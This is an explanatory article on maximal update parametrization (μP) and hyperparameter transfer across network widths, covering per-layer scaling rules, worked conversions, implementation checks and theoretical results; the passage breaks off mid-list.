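# Maximal update parametrization (μP) and hyperparameter transfer from small to large networks

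## Why settings tuned on a small network fail on a large one

Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for changing a neural network's starting weights and learning rates as the network grows. Engineers use it to tune those settings on a small network and then copy them to a large one. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the rules in 2021, and *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used them to build a tuning method called μTransfer. Without such rules, settings that work well on the small network tend to work badly on the large one and sometimes make its training fail.

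### What the settings control

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result on, usually through a simple nonlinear function. The multiplication is written Y = WX, where X is the inputs, W the weights and Y the outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, and the number of inputs is the layer's fan-in. A network's width is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (a word or part of one).

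The weights' values before training are called the initialization. Each weight is usually drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1/n, where n is the fan-in. Each output is a sum of n products of a weight and an input. If the inputs have size about one and the weights are independent of them, the variances of these products add up, so a weight variance of 1/n gives outputs of size about one at any n.

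Training then lowers the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of data and computes the gradient ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the update W ← W − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. Training is slow if η is too small, but if η is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise and never come back down.

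Language models are more often trained with Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For each weight, Adam keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by about η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying every gradient by 100 also multiplies both m and √v by 100, so the step stays the same. The learning rate is therefore roughly the farthest a weight can move in one step, whatever the gradient's size. In a wider layer, more weights move that far at once, and their effects on each output can add up.

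Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Software libraries used to do this indirectly, by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the penalty and true decay are equivalent under SGD, after a rescaling, but differ under Adam. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, AdamW, takes the ordinary Adam step and applies the shrinkage separately.

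AdamW comes in two forms, and the difference matters a good deal for transfer. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, where λ is the decay coefficient. (A schedule may scale λ up or down over the run, but the learning rate does not affect the decay.) PyTorch, a widely used software library, multiplies them by 1 − ηλ instead, where η is the learning rate. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, call the original form independent weight decay and the PyTorch form standard. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the standard form shrinks the weights by one part in 10,000 per step. Cutting η tenfold reduces that to one part in 100,000, but does not change the shrinkage under the independent form. At any single learning rate, rescaling λ turns either form into the other. The two behave differently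 when a rule changes η with the size of the network, as μP does.

The learning rate, the initialization scale and the decay coefficient are all hyperparameters: settings that people choose, as opposed to weights, which training finds.

### The cost of tuning at full size

On a small network, good hyperparameters can be found with a sweep, which means trying several settings and keeping the best. On a large network, a sweep is prohibitively expensive. Training a model with N parameters (mostly weights) on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, a common approximation that Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026) also use in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*. Trying five learning rates at full size takes five full runs. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the main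 phase of a single run often lasts weeks or months, and they call the cost of trial and error at that scale unacceptable.

A thorough search takes a lot of compute even on smaller models. Li and colleagues (*Predictable Scale*, 2025) trained 3,700 language models to learn how the best learning rate and batch size vary with scale. They used nearly one million Nvidia H800 GPU hours and about 100 trillion tokens.

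So people tune on a small model, the proxy, and hope to learn something about the large one, the target. They can fit a formula for how the best settings change with size and extrapolate it, as Li and colleagues did. Alternatively, they can express the settings in units that keep the best values the same as size changes, then copy those values to the target. This copying is called hyperparameter transfer.

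Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, defines a parametrization as a list of exponents that set how each layer's initial variance and the learning rate shrink as powers of the width. Under standard parametrization (SP), the initial variance is 1/fan-in, and all layers share one learning rate that does not depend on width. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) describes SP as the dominant practice for large models, with the learning rate retuned at each scale. Under Hayou's definition, a learning rate transfers if its best value converges to a positive number as the width goes to infinity. Convergence to zero does not count, because a network with a learning rate of zero does not train.

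### How far the best learning rate moves

In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lingle (2024) trained transformers under SP at three widths, using five learning rates spaced a factor of four apart at each width. Each model had 24 layers and was trained on about 33 billion tokens of web text using Adam without weight decay. The entries below are losses on text outside the training set.

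| Learning rate η | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.841 | 3.013 | 2.738 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.757 | 2.967 | 2.902 |
| 2⁻⁶ | 3.706 | 2.987 | 7.247 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.879 | 3.383 | 7.477 |
| 2⁻² | 4.030 | 7.403 | 7.314 |

The best learning rate is 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) at width 128, 2⁻⁸ at width 512 and 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) at width 2048. Using the best rate for width 128 at width 2048 gives a loss of 7.247, compared with 2.738 at the best rate for that width. At the higher loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in 1,400, compared with one in 15 at the lower loss. The wide model has about 256 times as many parameters as the narrow one, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, yet its loss at the copied rate is higher than the narrow model's loss at every learning rate in the table.

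The failure is harder to notice when the width increases from 512 to 2048. Copying the learning rate of 2⁻⁸ gives a loss of 2.902, which is lower than the smaller model's 2.967, so an engineer with no other runs to compare might well accept it. The right learning rate would have reduced the loss to 2.738, so the copied rate misses about 70% of the improvement possible with the extra width.

The best learning rate clearly falls as width grows, but the table can't establish how fast. Its fourfold steps between rates are too coarse, each entry is a single run with the same random seed, and the best rate at width 2048 is the lowest that Lingle tried, so the true optimum there may be lower. The best rates in the table fall sixteenfold for a sixteenfold increase in width, or as 1/n. But a parabola through each minimum and its two neighbors puts the optimum near 2⁻⁶·⁵ at width 128 and 2⁻⁷·⁶ at width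 512, which is only about a halving for four times the width, or 1/√n. Two such points are weak evidence, but they agree with Haas and colleagues, who found that best rates under SP commonly fall at about 1/√n, more slowly than the 1/n that the theory of very wide networks predicts.

The problem also affects networks other than transformers and optimizers other than Adam. *Tensor Programs V* reports a learning-rate sweep on a much simpler network, with two hidden layers, trained with SGD for 20 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images. As the width increased from 256 to 8192, the best learning rate under SP shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results, if not outright divergence, on the widest.

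More recent work on larger models also shows the best learning rate falling as models grow, and shows that it falls with more training data too. Zhou and colleagues fitted a rule to language models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, under standard initialization, in which the best rate is proportional to N^−0.22 · D^−0.35, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. By that formula, the best rate is about 40% lower for a tenfold larger model and about 55% lower for a tenfold longer run. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the weights, and the learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup, so the exponents may not hold for other architectures or schedules.

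Before 2022, researchers had no settled view of how the best hyperparameters change with model size. *Tensor Programs V* describes two contradictory practices. Researchers pursuing record results often tuned each model size separately, while many others fixed all the hyperparameters when comparing models, as if the same values were best for every model.

### Why the right units help

The same paper explains its remedy with an example that involves no network. The example applies a fixed function f to c(x₁ + … + xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The task is to choose the number c that minimizes the average of f.

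Since variances add, the sum has a typical size of √n, and c(x₁ + … + xₙ) has a typical size of c√n. The best c therefore shrinks as n grows, to keep c√n at the best size for f. If that size is 1, the best c is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000. Reusing 0.1 at n = 10,000 gives a typical size of 10. A value of c tuned on the small problem is wrong for the large one, for the same reason that a value of η tuned at width 128 is wrong for a wider network.

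Now write c = α/√n and tune α. By the central limit theorem the scaled sum approaches a bell curve with standard deviation α, so

E f(c(x₁ + … + xₙ)) → E f(N(0, α²)) as n → ∞.

The right-hand side does not contain n, so once n is large enough for the two sides to be close, the best α hardly changes. It is about one at both n = 100 and n = 10,000. This depends on the power of n in c. With c = α/n the sum would vanish as n grew, and with c = α it would blow up, so in both cases the best α would change with n.

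In the analogy, the random numbers stand for initial weights, n for the width, c for a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, and f for the network's performance after training. Tuning in SP is like tuning c, and tuning in μP is like tuning α. A real network has many such constants, and *Tensor Programs V* stresses that the units of the initialization and of the different layers' learning rates need correcting together. The √n also assumes that the terms in the sum are independent. Training makes them correlated, because updates push the weights in directions that depend on the inputs. Sums of correlated terms can grow like n instead, so μP needs different powers of the width for different layers. Finally, the best α settles only when n is large, so the best α for a proxy that is too narrow is a poor guide for wider networks.

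### What "transfer" claims

Suppose that a learning rate does carry over. People can easily hear more in that than it contains.

The claim behind μTransfer is that the best settings carry over, so the learning rate that minimizes the proxy's loss also minimizes the target's, or comes close. The claim does not cover how low the target's loss will be. Someone could have known in advance that 2⁻¹⁰ would be the best of Lingle's five learning rates at width 2048 without knowing that the loss there would be 2.738.

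Predicting the loss requires a different tool, a scaling law, which is a curve fitted to the losses of smaller or shorter runs and extended to larger ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish these laws from the ones that describe how the best hyperparameters change. Zhou and colleagues fit both kinds separately in one study. For a fixed model, their loss follows L₀ + A·D^−γ, where D is the number of tokens, while the best learning rate has its own formula. Losses can follow a smooth curve across models even if the best learning rate changes from one to the next, provided that someone retunes each model.

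It is a much stronger claim that behavior carries over, so that the target answers questions, makes mistakes or refuses requests as the proxy does. This would be partly undesirable, since people pay for the larger model because it can do things the smaller one cannot. The loss is an average over many tokens, and a matching learning rate does not determine what the model does on any particular one. *Tensor Programs V* deals mainly with training loss, and it extends its results to loss on new data only where regularization (weight decay and other devices against overfitting) is not what limits performance. It gives further training on a small dataset as an example where transfer may not suffice.

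## How the width scaling rules are derived

In the example with c and α, the right power of n came from working out the size of a sum of n random numbers. μP comes from repeating this calculation for every sum in a network, both before training and after the weights have started to change.

*Tensor Programs V* starts from three requirements, which should hold throughout training at any width:

- Every activation (the number a unit produces) has a typical size of order one.
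- The network's output does not grow with width.
- Every weight matrix changes as much as possible, in powers of the width, without making training diverge.

A quantity is of order one if it stays between two fixed positive bounds at any network width. The first two requirements keep numbers within a range that the nonlinear functions and number formats can handle. The third gives maximal update parametrization its name and rules out meeting the other two by freezing some of the layers. If a matrix barely changes during training in a very wide network, its learning rate matters in the proxy but has almost no effect in the target, so tuning it on the proxy is pointless.

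### One training step in a small linear network

*Tensor Programs V* uses the network f(x) = VᵀUx to show how SP fails. Here x is a number, and U and V are vectors of n weights each. Unit i computes Uᵢx, and the output is the sum of VᵢUᵢx over all n units. U has fan-in 1 and V has fan-in n, so under SP the entries of U start with variance 1 and those of V with variance 1/n.

Take x = 1 and the loss ½(y − f)², where y is the target value, and suppose the output is 0.1 too low. The gradient is −0.1·U for the weights V, and −0.1·V for the weights U. One SGD step with a learning rate of 1 therefore replaces V with V + θU and U with U + θV, where θ = 0.1. The new output is

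f = VᵀU + θUᵀU + θVᵀV + θ²UᵀV.

The problem is UᵀU, which is close to n because it is a sum of n squares that average one. A step that should raise the output by 0.1 raises it by about 102 at n = 1,024 and about 410 at n = 4,096.

Under μP, the entries of V start with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. The learning rate is η/n for V and ηn for U, where η is the base learning rate, the one number that people tune. With η = 1 the same step gives

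f = VᵀU + (θ/n)UᵀU + θn·VᵀV + θ²UᵀV.

The typical sizes of the four terms are as follows.

| Term | SP, n = 1,024 | SP, n = 4,096 | μP, n = 1,024 | μP, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old output | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.03 | ±0.02 |
| Effect of changing V | 102 | 410 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of changing U | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of both changes combined | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.0003 | ±0.0002 |

Under μP the output rises by 0.2 at both widths, twice what it should, so halving η corrects the step at both. Under SP, the learning rate that corrects the error in one step is about 1/(n + 1), or 0.00098 at the smaller width and 0.00024 at the larger. So the best η transfers under μP and falls fourfold under SP, at least for a single step of a very simple network.

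If we keep SP and make its one learning rate proportional to 1/n, the output changes by the right amount, but nearly all of the change comes from V. The update to U contributes only 1/1,025 of the change at n = 1,024 and 1/4,097 at n = 4,096, so the input layer learns less as the network gets wider.

*Tensor Programs V* found the same imbalance in transformers trained under SP with Adam. Over the first few steps, the changes in the logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities for the next token) grew with width, while the word embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) changed by the same amount at every width. A global learning rate low enough to keep a very wide model's logits from changing too much would leave its embeddings almost untrained.

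### Random sums and correlated sums

The scaling rules depend on two kinds of sum, and the linear network contains both. Before training, the products in VᵀU have random signs and mostly cancel, which makes it a random sum. The products in UᵀU are all positive, which makes it a correlated sum. For terms of a fixed size, a random sum grows like √n, as in the example with c and α, so quadrupling the width only doubles it. A correlated sum grows like n by the law of large numbers, because its terms have a nonzero average.

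In a hidden layer with an n × n weight matrix W and inputs x₁, …, xₙ of size about one, each output starts as a sum of n random terms. The usual initial weights, of size 1/√n, already keep this sum at order one.

Weight updates need a different scaling from the initial weights. For a single training example, SGD changes the weight in row i and column j by −η·gᵢ·xⱼ, where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's i-th output. When the same input passes through the layer again, this update shifts output i by −η·gᵢ·(x₁² + … + xₙ²). The squares can't cancel, so their sum grows like n. For a different input x′, the sum is over the products xⱼx′ⱼ, and it still grows like n if the two inputs are correlated, which μP assumes is normally the case. To keep the shift from growing with width, each entry of the update can therefore be only about 1/n in size, compared with 1/√n for the initial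 weights.

For hidden layers, Adam's learning rate η has to be proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, to keep the first step's effect on each output constant as width grows. Adam's first step moves each weight by about η in whichever direction lowers the loss, so for the same input each output shifts by η(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|). If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, |xⱼ| averages about 0.8, so a learning rate of 0.001 shifts each output by 0.82 at n = 1,024 and by 3.3 at n = 4,096. Lowering η to 0.00025 at the larger width brings the shift back to 0.82.

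*Tensor Programs V* gives this argument for Adam informally, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the formal theory of infinitely wide networks to Adam and similar optimizers. The rule relies on two idealizations. The theory holds the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity, whereas real runs usually have many more steps than units per layer. The rule also assumes complete correlation, but *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) measured intermediate values that changed a good deal during training.

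### The rules for each type of layer

The derivation depends on which dimensions of a weight matrix grow with the network's width. In a hidden matrix, both grow. In input weights only the number of outputs grows, and in output weights only the number of inputs does. The table gives μP's rules from *Tensor Programs V*, with SP's value in brackets where it differs. Each learning-rate entry is a multiplier on the base learning rate.

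| | Input weights and all biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² (SP: 1/fan-in) |
| SGD learning rate | fan-out (SP: 1) | 1 | 1/fan-in (SP: 1) |
| Adam learning rate | 1 | 1/fan-in (SP: 1) | 1/fan-in (SP: 1) |

Input weights are the easy case because each unit sums over the same number of inputs however wide the network is. Their initial values and updates can therefore both be of order one. A bias, a number added to a unit's sum, behaves like a weight on a constant input of 1.

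The output is a sum of n terms, and the weights and activations in it become correlated during training, so the output weights and their updates both need to have size 1/n. The initial output weights have to be smaller than the initial hidden weights, even though both are random, because training pushes the last hidden activations in the direction of the output weights V, which is how those activations can change the output. If the output weights had size 1/√n, activations that line up with V would produce an output of size √n. The initial hidden weights can have size 1/√n because a square random matrix with entries of that size cannot lengthen any input by much more than a factor of two, however closely the input is correlated with it.

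The SGD row follows from these sizes. The gradient reaches the hidden layers through the output weights, which have size 1/n, so the gradient for each hidden weight also has size about 1/n. Updates to hidden weights should be this size, so their learning rate doesn't depend on n. The gradients for the input weights are equally small, but those weights should move by order one, so their rate is proportional to n. The gradients for the output weights are of order one, but their updates should have size about 1/n, so their rate is proportional to 1/n. The size of Adam's updates doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so each of its rates is proportional to the desired update size.

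In a transformer, the token and position embeddings are input weights, since the vocabulary and context length stay fixed as the model widens. The gains and biases of layer normalization, which rescales each token's activations to a standard size, are also input weights. The matrices inside the attention and feed-forward blocks are hidden weights, and the final matrix that produces the logits is an output weight. If the layers differ in width, the rule for hidden weights uses fan-in because that is the number of terms in each sum.

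Adam divides by √v + ε, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Hidden gradients shrink like 1/n under μP, so a fixed ε is no longer negligible in a wide enough network. *Tensor Programs V* recommends scaling ε by 1/fan-in in that case.

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) report a problem with the table's constant Adam rate for embeddings. In *u-μP*, a variant of μP for training with low-precision numbers, they made that rate proportional to 1/√n and got better results as width increased. The derivation above gives no reason for this factor. It fixes the largest power of n at which the updates stay under control, and a smaller power can still work better in a network of finite size.

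### Attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others. For each token, the model computes a query q and a key k, both lists of d numbers. The score that determines how much one token attends to another is based on the dot product q₁k₁ + … + q_d k_d, which transformers usually divide by √d. At initialization, the queries and keys are nearly independent, so the dot product behaves like a random sum, whose typical size grows as √d. Dividing by √d therefore keeps the initial scores about the same size at any d.

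Training makes queries and keys correlated, because it raises a useful attention score by making the query more like the matching key. Their dot product then grows like the head dimension d, so scores divided by √d still grow like √d. μP therefore divides by d. To leave the model unchanged at some starting size d₀, *Tensor Programs V* multiplies the dot product by √d₀/d and by a tunable constant.

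Transformers have several attention heads, each with its own queries and keys, and d is the size of one head. Many model families, including GPT-3, grow wider by adding heads of the same size. The number of terms in the dot product then stays the same, so dividing by d or √d doesn't affect how the scores change with width.

### Converting settings from width 256 to width 4,096

Rules such as "variance 1/fan-in²" specify how a setting changes with width, but not its value at any particular width. Engineers usually set these values by choosing a base width n₀ at which μP and SP coincide. Every correction to SP then uses the ratio n/n₀ instead of n. Under Adam, the hidden learning rate is η·n₀/n and the initial variance of the output weights is (1/n)·(n₀/n).

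Suppose the base width n₀ is 256, and a sweep on a proxy of that width gives a best Adam learning rate of 0.004. The target has a width n of 4,096, so n/n₀ is 16. The proxy has four attention heads of size 64. The target also has four heads, so that their size grows to 1,024 and the example shows the effect of the attention rule.

| Setting | Proxy, width 256 | Target, width 4,096, μP | Target, width 4,096, SP |
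|---|---|---|---|
| Adam rate, embeddings and biases | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Adam rate, hidden weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Adam rate, output weights | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Initial variance, hidden weights | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 1/4,096 |
| Initial variance, output weights | 1/256 | 1/65,536 | 1/4,096 |
| Attention multiplier | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/32 |

The hidden variances are for matrices whose fan-in equals the width. With SGD instead of Adam, the target network's learning rate would be 16 times the small network's for embeddings and biases, the same for hidden matrices, and one-sixteenth as large for the output layer.

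The base width can differ from the proxy's width. To keep the target an ordinary SP model, an engineer can set n₀ = 4,096, the target's width, and apply the rules to the narrower proxy. A tuned learning rate means little without its base width. If someone copied η = 0.004 from this example but used a base width of 512, the target's hidden layers would train at 0.0005, twice the intended rate. Blake and colleagues note that researchers have settled on a base width of 256 without a principled reason.

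### One parametrization in several forms

Published tables of μP often look different from the one above and yet describe the same networks. The explanation lies in a family of rules that *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), the preprint in which Yang and Hu proposed μP, calls abc-parametrizations. Each weight matrix in the family has three constants:

- A, a fixed multiplier, so that the network computes with A·w, where w holds the numbers that training adjusts;
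- B, the standard deviation of w at initialization;
- C, the learning rate for w.

An abc-parametrization states which power of the width each constant follows, for each type of layer. SP and μP both belong to the family.

Different choices of A, B and C can produce exactly the same training run. Under Adam, for any θ > 0, nothing the network computes changes if

A → Aθ, B → B/θ, C → C/θ.

The network uses w only through the product A·w. The initial size of this product is AB, which stays the same because θ cancels. Each Adam step moves w by about C, and so moves A·w by about AC, where θ cancels again. Under SGD, the gradient with respect to w contains an extra factor of A, so a step moves A·w by an amount proportional to A²C. The third replacement is therefore C → C/θ².

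The output weights in the worked example have A = 1, B = 1/256 and C = 0.00025 at width 4,096. Taking θ = 1/16 gives A = 1/16, B = 1/16 and C = 0.004. The output weights then have the same initial variance and Adam rate as in the proxy, and the model divides its logits by 16 instead. This version is easier to program. It also lets a transformer share one matrix between its input embeddings and output weights, a common design, because the two now follow the same scaling rules for initialization and learning rate. Two published versions of μP for Adam are equivalent if AB and AC scale the same way in both for every layer.

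The symmetry holds for the optimizer's steps but not for standard weight decay, which multiplies w by 1 − Cλ. In the example, the second form would shrink the output weights 16 times as fast as the first at the same λ. Two implementations that match without weight decay can therefore behave differently with it.

Yang and Hu also proved that every abc-parametrization that is stable and trains at all falls into one of two classes as the width goes to infinity. In the feature learning class, the network's internal representations change substantially during training. In the other class, often called lazy learning, the network stays close to its linear approximation at initialization. Under SGD, SP's learning rate must shrink as 1/n to keep the network stable, which puts SP in the lazy class. μP is the member of the family in which every matrix learns as much as it can, though this does not by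 itself establish that hyperparameters transfer.

### The rules as a limit on stretching

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, replace the table with a single statement. It uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The condition is that for every layer, the spectral norm of the weights and the spectral norm of each update both scale as

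√(fan-out/fan-in).

The required spectral norm of a weight matrix follows from the sizes of the activations. A list of m numbers of order one has a length of about √m, so a layer that turns fan-in such numbers into fan-out such numbers multiplies the length by about √(fan-out/fan-in). If the input lies in the direction that the matrix stretches most, the spectral norm must equal that factor. The input lies in that direction for an SGD update from one example, because each row of the update is a multiple of the input. Random initial weights stretch any typical input by close to the maximum, provided that the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs.

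Converting norms back into ordinary settings gives one formula for the initial standard deviation and one for the SGD learning rate:

- standard deviation: (1/√fan-in) · min(1, √(fan-out/fan-in))
- learning rate: fan-out/fan-in

These rules apply to every layer without special cases. They give the input column of the table when fan-in is fixed, the output column when fan-out is fixed, and the hidden column when both are proportional to n.

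How much the weights of a wide network move in training depends on whether the change is measured weight by weight or by the spectral norm. In a hidden matrix of width 4,096, a typical initial weight has size 1/64 and a typical entry of an update has size 1/4,096, so a typical weight changes by less than 2%. Yet the spectral norm of the update is about 1, compared with about 2 for the initial matrix. The initial matrix spreads its effect over thousands of directions, while the update concentrates on the one or few directions in which the inputs lie.

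Large batches could weaken this argument, since each update is then an average of the updates from many examples. Yang and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 images, using small networks with 300-unit hidden layers. Even for large batches, the effective number of directions in an update stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, and the updates remained well aligned with their inputs. Their proof still assumes that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows and that the contributions of different examples and steps do not cancel exactly.

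The condition also shows that the fault in SP is at the output layer. An output layer with 4,096 inputs and one output should have a spectral norm of about 1/64, but SP initializes it at about 1. Once training aligns the last activations with the output weights, the output is up to 64 times too large.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the condition further by measuring the size of a vector with its root-mean-square entry instead of its length. This removes the factor √(fan-out/fan-in), so every weight matrix and every update must have a norm of order one. The condition does not depend on the optimizer, so someone with a new optimizer can work out how large its updates are and choose the learning rate that gives them the right norm.

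### Checking an implementation

Mistakes in applying μP are easy to make and hard to notice, because a model with one wrong exponent still runs and usually still learns. *Tensor Programs V* proposes a coordinate check to catch them. The engineer builds the same model at several widths, trains each for a few steps on small batches, and plots the typical size of each layer's activations against width. μP predicts flat lines. A rising line points to a layer whose weights or updates are too large, and a line that falls toward zero points to one where they are too small. The check takes very little compute compared with a hyperparameter sweep.

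Plotting how far the activations have moved since initialization is safer than plotting their size. If an engineer leaves a transformer in SP and divides its global learning rate by the width, the embeddings keep their initial size at every width. A plot of their size is therefore flat, even though training changes them less as width grows. A plot of the change falls with width, which reveals the error.

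The output logits and the attention scores can shrink with width even in a correct implementation. Both are sums divided by a power of the width that suits correlated terms, but at initialization the terms are random, so the results shrink like 1/√n. With the settings in the worked example, and final activations of size about 1, the logits start at a size of about 1 in the proxy and about 1/4 in the target. This difference fades after a few steps, but it can make a narrow proxy train differently from the target and shift its best hyperparameters. *Tensor Programs V* recommends initializing the output weights and the query weights to zero, which makes the logits and the attention scores start at zero at every width, and found no harm to performance.

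A second test compares training loss across widths. With the same base hyperparameters, a wider μP model's loss should be no higher than a narrower one's at any point in training, apart from noise. *Tensor Programs V* tested this with a four-layer GPT-3-style transformer at widths from 256 to 32,768. The wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout, except for a brief stretch around 100 million tokens, which the paper attributes to noise because each width had only one run. An engineer can apply the test early in training and stop as soon as a wider model falls behind.

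The test can miss a fault if the widths are too small or the learning rate is too low. In one of the paper's SP experiments with a small learning rate, wider models kept doing better until the pattern broke at a width of 2,048, so a test that stopped at 1,024 would have missed the problem.

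## What theory proves about transfer and what it leaves unexplained

μP keeps the size of every activation and update steady as a network widens, but it doesn't follow that the best learning rate stays the same. Researchers have proved that it settles for some simple networks. For a transformer trained with Adam the evidence is still experimental, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a proof for generic settings as an open question.

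### The infinite-width limit

Under μP, the random initial weights average out as the width n goes to infinity, like the random numbers in the example with c and α. Yang and Hu showed that, for fixed data and base hyperparameters, the network's output after any fixed number of steps t approaches a definite value. This limit belongs to the feature learning class.

As width grows, the loss after t steps therefore approaches a fixed curve L∞(η), where η is the base learning rate. If the curve has a single lowest point, at some η above zero, the best base learning rate for any wide enough network should be close to that η.

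An infinite-width limit is not enough for transfer, though. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges that SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n also has one, but that limit is lazy, and the paper argues that hyperparameters do not transfer there.

### The argument that only μP transfers

*Tensor Programs V* argues that μP should be the only parametrization that allows transfer across width. As Hayou describes the intuition, μP's infinite-width limit learns as much as any limit can, so no other parametrization's limit reaches a lower training loss. Under a different parametrization, tuning has to compensate by an amount that depends on width. For instance, if the hidden layers' learning rate shrinks too fast as width grows, wider networks learn less at the same base rate, so the best base rate grows with width. Hayou describes this happening under the neural tangent parametrization, the best-known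 member of the lazy class. Under SP, the best rate instead falls to zero as width grows.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) proves that the best hyperparameters can converge in the way transfer requires only if the parametrization is optimal. It assumes, without proof, that they do converge under μP. According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), Littwin and Yang proved in 2023 that μP is the only parametrization in a large class that has a range of desirable properties.

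The strength of that result depends on the case for those properties. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites large-scale experiments from 2024 that led to a parametrization not equivalent to μP, which did no worse in practice. This weakens the claim that engineers need μP to get transfer, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns infinitely wide networks.

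### The puzzle of useful transfer

The small linear network f(x) = VᵀUx from the derivation of the rules shows what can go wrong even when transfer works perfectly. Take x = 1 again, let e = y − f be the error, and write u for UᵀU/n and v for n·VᵀV. One SGD step under μP changes these numbers as follows:

- f → f + ηe(u + v) + η²e²f
- u → u + 2ηef + η²e²v
- v → v + 2ηef + η²e²u

The width n affects only the random starting values, which approach f = 0, u = 1 and v = 1 as n grows. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* cites an earlier result of this kind for a two-layer linear network trained on a single example, where transfer follows without further assumptions. But the loss is also nearly the same at every width, so training the wide network would have no benefit.

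Hyperparameter transfer is useful only if the proxy is wide enough for its best hyperparameters to have converged, yet narrow enough that its loss and learned function have not. If those had converged too, the larger target model would be no better than the proxy. *Tensor Programs V* calls the general problem of explaining this difference a theoretical puzzle. It describes the best hyperparameters as a coarse property of the network, which converges quickly with width, and the trained function as a fine detail, which converges slowly, but it does not explain why the rates differ.

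Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers in the style of Meta's Llama models on Wikipedia text, using Adam and μP, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was essentially the best at every width, but the part of the loss that extra width can remove shrank with width n only as n^−0.52, or by a factor of about four over the whole range.

### A proof for deep linear networks

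Hayou's 2025 proof covers networks of the form f(x) = VᵀW_L⋯W₁W₀x, with no nonlinear functions between layers. Gradient descent trains the L hidden matrices on a fixed dataset, using every example at each step, while the input weights W₀ and output weights V stay at their initial values.

After one step, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate, f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_Lη^L. The higher powers come from changing several matrices at once. Under μP, φ₂ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n and φ₃ at least as fast as 1/n, so in a very wide network φ₁η is the only remaining term that depends on η. The squared error is then a parabola in η whose minimum has a simple formula. For one training example whose inputs have a mean square of one, the best rate is 1/L, because each of the L matrices moves the output by η times the error.

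At width n, the best learning rate for this first step differs from its infinite-width limit by at most order 1/√n, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. In simulations at widths from 128 to 8,192, the difference shrank at about this speed up to width 1,024 and faster after that. Hayou has no explanation for the change.

Later training steps are harder to analyze because more terms of the polynomial in the learning rate η remain at infinite width. With three hidden matrices, the output after two steps contains a term in η⁸ even in that limit. Hayou proved that every coefficient converges as width grows, and that the best learning rate therefore converges to a positive number if the limiting loss curve has a single lowest point. The theorem gives no speed of convergence for steps after the first, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether a proxy of width 256 is wide enough.

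The proof also involves few of μP's rules. It assumes gradient descent with the input and output layers frozen, and in that setting SP and μP differ only in the size of the initial output weights. The proof doesn't cover μP's separate learning rates for each type of layer, including its rates for Adam. In experiments, Hayou found that the best learning rate also held steady across widths for nonlinear networks trained with Adam, in runs of up to 100 steps.

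### How fast the best settings must converge

Ghosh and colleagues turned the puzzle into a comparison of three quantities:

- The loss gap a is the difference between the best loss at width n and the best loss at infinite width.
- The hyperparameter gap b is the distance between the best settings at those two widths.
- The transfer cost c is the extra loss of an infinitely wide network that uses the best settings for width n.

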